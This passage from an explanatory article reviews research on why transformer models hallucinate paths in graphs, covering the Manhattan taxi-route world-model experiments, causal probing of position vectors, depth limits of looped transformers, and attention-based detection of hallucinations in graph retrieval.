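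The mixture is an assumption, since the researchers did not measure its weights in a trained model. It also leaves out the target, which the model must use to find a path, and it fits the reported errors poorly. With about 11 edges per node, a jump over one intermediate node would become the top choice only if λ₂ were about 11 times λ₁. For a three-hop jump along a single route, λ₃ would have to be over 100 times λ₁. The formula shows how an invented edge can gain probability, but it probably does not explain why these models chose one so often.

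### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A better-known experiment, in the 2024 paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training data were routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides, written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Each model learned to predict the next direction and was never given the map.

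The researchers made three sets of training routes: shortest paths, paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. All the resulting models gave valid routes for 96–99% of new pairs of places. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

They then tested whether each model treats an intersection as the same place regardless of how the taxi got there. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation possible after one is possible after the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

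The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. It included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added some to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not random.

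The detour test shows the practical effect by replacing some of the model's moves with other legal ones. The table gives the percentage of valid routes at different rates of random replacement.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

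The shortest paths in the training data average just under 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about a third of rides would contain one. The model's share of valid routes fell by 30 points, so it seems almost any detour was enough to ruin a route. The random-walk model did far better, but it also had over 30 times as many training routes, so the type of route may not be the only reason.

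More training helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model on the same random walks for six epochs instead of one. It scored 0.65 on the same-place test and gave valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours. A model that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and 95%. This is consistent with the path compression results, where accuracy also rose over the first seven epochs.

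### A good map and a lost position

A model may invent a street because its map is wrong, or because its map is right but it has the taxi in the wrong place. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the 2024 random-walk model to find out which.

For each intersection, researchers averaged the model's internal vectors when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. Comparing a new vector with the resulting vectors identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

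A vector that can be read from a model may still play no part in its answers, so Beckmann and colleagues changed the vectors and checked the model's next move. In 200 scenes, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position and added the vector for a different intersection next to the destination. The model made the right move for the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with 0% without the change and 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections. This is causal evidence that the model uses these vectors to navigate.

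The evidence for streets is a little weaker. When the researchers inserted an intersection's vector and gave the model a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

The errors arose mostly because the model lost track of the taxi's position. The model stores the vectors for thousands of intersections in a small space, so they overlap. When a taxi has travelled far and is still a long way from its destination, the signal for its position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The model may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's position. Training almost never included such situations. Training rides began nine moves from their destination, while the map test used pairs of intersections with a median distance of 32 moves.

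Strengthening the correct position signal throughout the tests raised the share of rides with only legal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. With adversarial detours, which force the model to take its least likely legal move, the share of rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The score on the same-place test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from that test, including 94 that the model had failed. The model had the right intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, and made its mistakes when continuing from there.

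The model gives similar vectors to intersections that allow the same moves, so when it confuses two of them, its move is often still legal. According to Beckmann and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) had already found signs of this grouping in other sequence models. The 2025 study tests a model by fitting it repeatedly to small invented data sets and checking whether it extrapolates as the real system would.

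Only the models trained on random walks had a good map. The same method reliably identified just 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. For those two models, the 2024 conclusion that the map is incoherent still looks right. The path compression experiments used only shortest paths, so their models may have had poor maps for the same reason.

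### Success up to eight hops and collapse at ten

A model can also fail because a path is longer than any in its training data. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a directed path joins two nodes, using only pairs one to five hops apart. The model repeats one block of layers, and each repetition is a thinking step. A mask lets each node exchange information only with its neighbours, so information moves at most one hop per step.

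With at least as many steps as hops, the model had 100% accuracy up to eight hops. At ten hops its accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. Errors that add up over a path would lower accuracy gradually, so they can't explain this sudden drop. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers did worse, scoring 77% at six hops and falling to chance by eight.

The limit depends on the size of the model's internal vectors. With vectors of 256 numbers instead of 128, accuracy at ten hops averaged 84%, and with 384 it was between 88% and 100% in all five runs. No version did better than chance at 12 hops, so tripling the size extended the range by only about two hops.

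Chen also showed that a training method can teach a shortcut. In one version, training scored the model's answer after every step instead of only after the last. One step isn't enough to determine whether two nodes 12 hops apart are connected, so a model without a shortcut would be right 50% of the time. This one was right 65% of the time. Chen suggests that it estimated the answer from cues such as how many edges the start node has. The model then scored at chance on ten-hop questions, even with enough steps. This evidence is also causal, because only the scoring during training changed.

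None of these errors is an invented edge, since the model receives the graph as a mask and answers only yes or no. In a separate task, Chen gave the facts as shuffled sentences such as "Alice is the parent of Bob". Accuracy fell gradually with chain length, from about 82% for five facts, the longest chains in training, to near chance for nine.

In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned large language models to name the next node on a path. On paths longer than those in training, several models scored well below random guessing, which suggests a systematic mistake. In one type of error the researchers describe, the model chooses the right branch but names a node closer to the target than the correct one. This skipped step resembles those in path compression, but it occurred in models that had already been trained on ordinary text.

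### Attention to the shortest route

Researchers can't retrain a large commercial model to test an explanation, but they can look inside open models as they answer. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The researchers gave 20 facts about films to Llama 2 7B and asked it 5,000 questions that each needed one fact.

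For each answer, they added up the attention on the facts that lie on the shortest path between the question and the correct answer, and subtracted the attention on everything else. The median difference was 0.727, so about 86% of the attention went to the path in the median case. They also measured how closely the model's internal vectors for the answer matched the vectors for the supplied facts, and split the answers at the median of each measure. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, with a similar test on two-hop questions for comparison.

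| Attention on the path | Match with the facts | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 |
| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 |

The researchers interpret too much attention on the shortest path as reliance on a shortcut. The two-hop results fit this interpretation, but the one-hop results fit it only in part. Among answers that matched the facts poorly, those with high attention on the path were wrong half as often as those with low attention.

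Li, Han and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same one-hop results in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. They found that average attention on the path differed between right and wrong answers by 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for the match with the facts.

"Shortcut" is also an odd name for this pattern. In a one-hop question, the shortest path is the fact that contains the answer, so a model that uses the prompt well should concentrate on it. The number of correct answers might explain the link between this pattern and errors. A question with many correct answers has more facts on its shortest paths, which raises the attention score, and it may also be harder to answer well. An answer counts as wrong here if it overlaps too little with the correct answer, so a wrong answer could name a real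 film or person from the prompt without inventing an edge.

All of this evidence is correlational, as *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* acknowledges. Li and colleagues write that one-hop questions let them establish causal relationships, but they measured attention without changing it. Shifting attention away from the path and checking whether the answers improve would test their explanation, much as Beckmann and colleagues tested theirs by changing the taxi's position.

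The researchers also trained a program to predict from these measurements which answers were wrong. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* reports that, using the two measures alone, the program ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues report the same score for a version that also used surface features of the answer, such as its length and number of commas. Without those features, their score was 66%, so these features probably account for much of the later result too.
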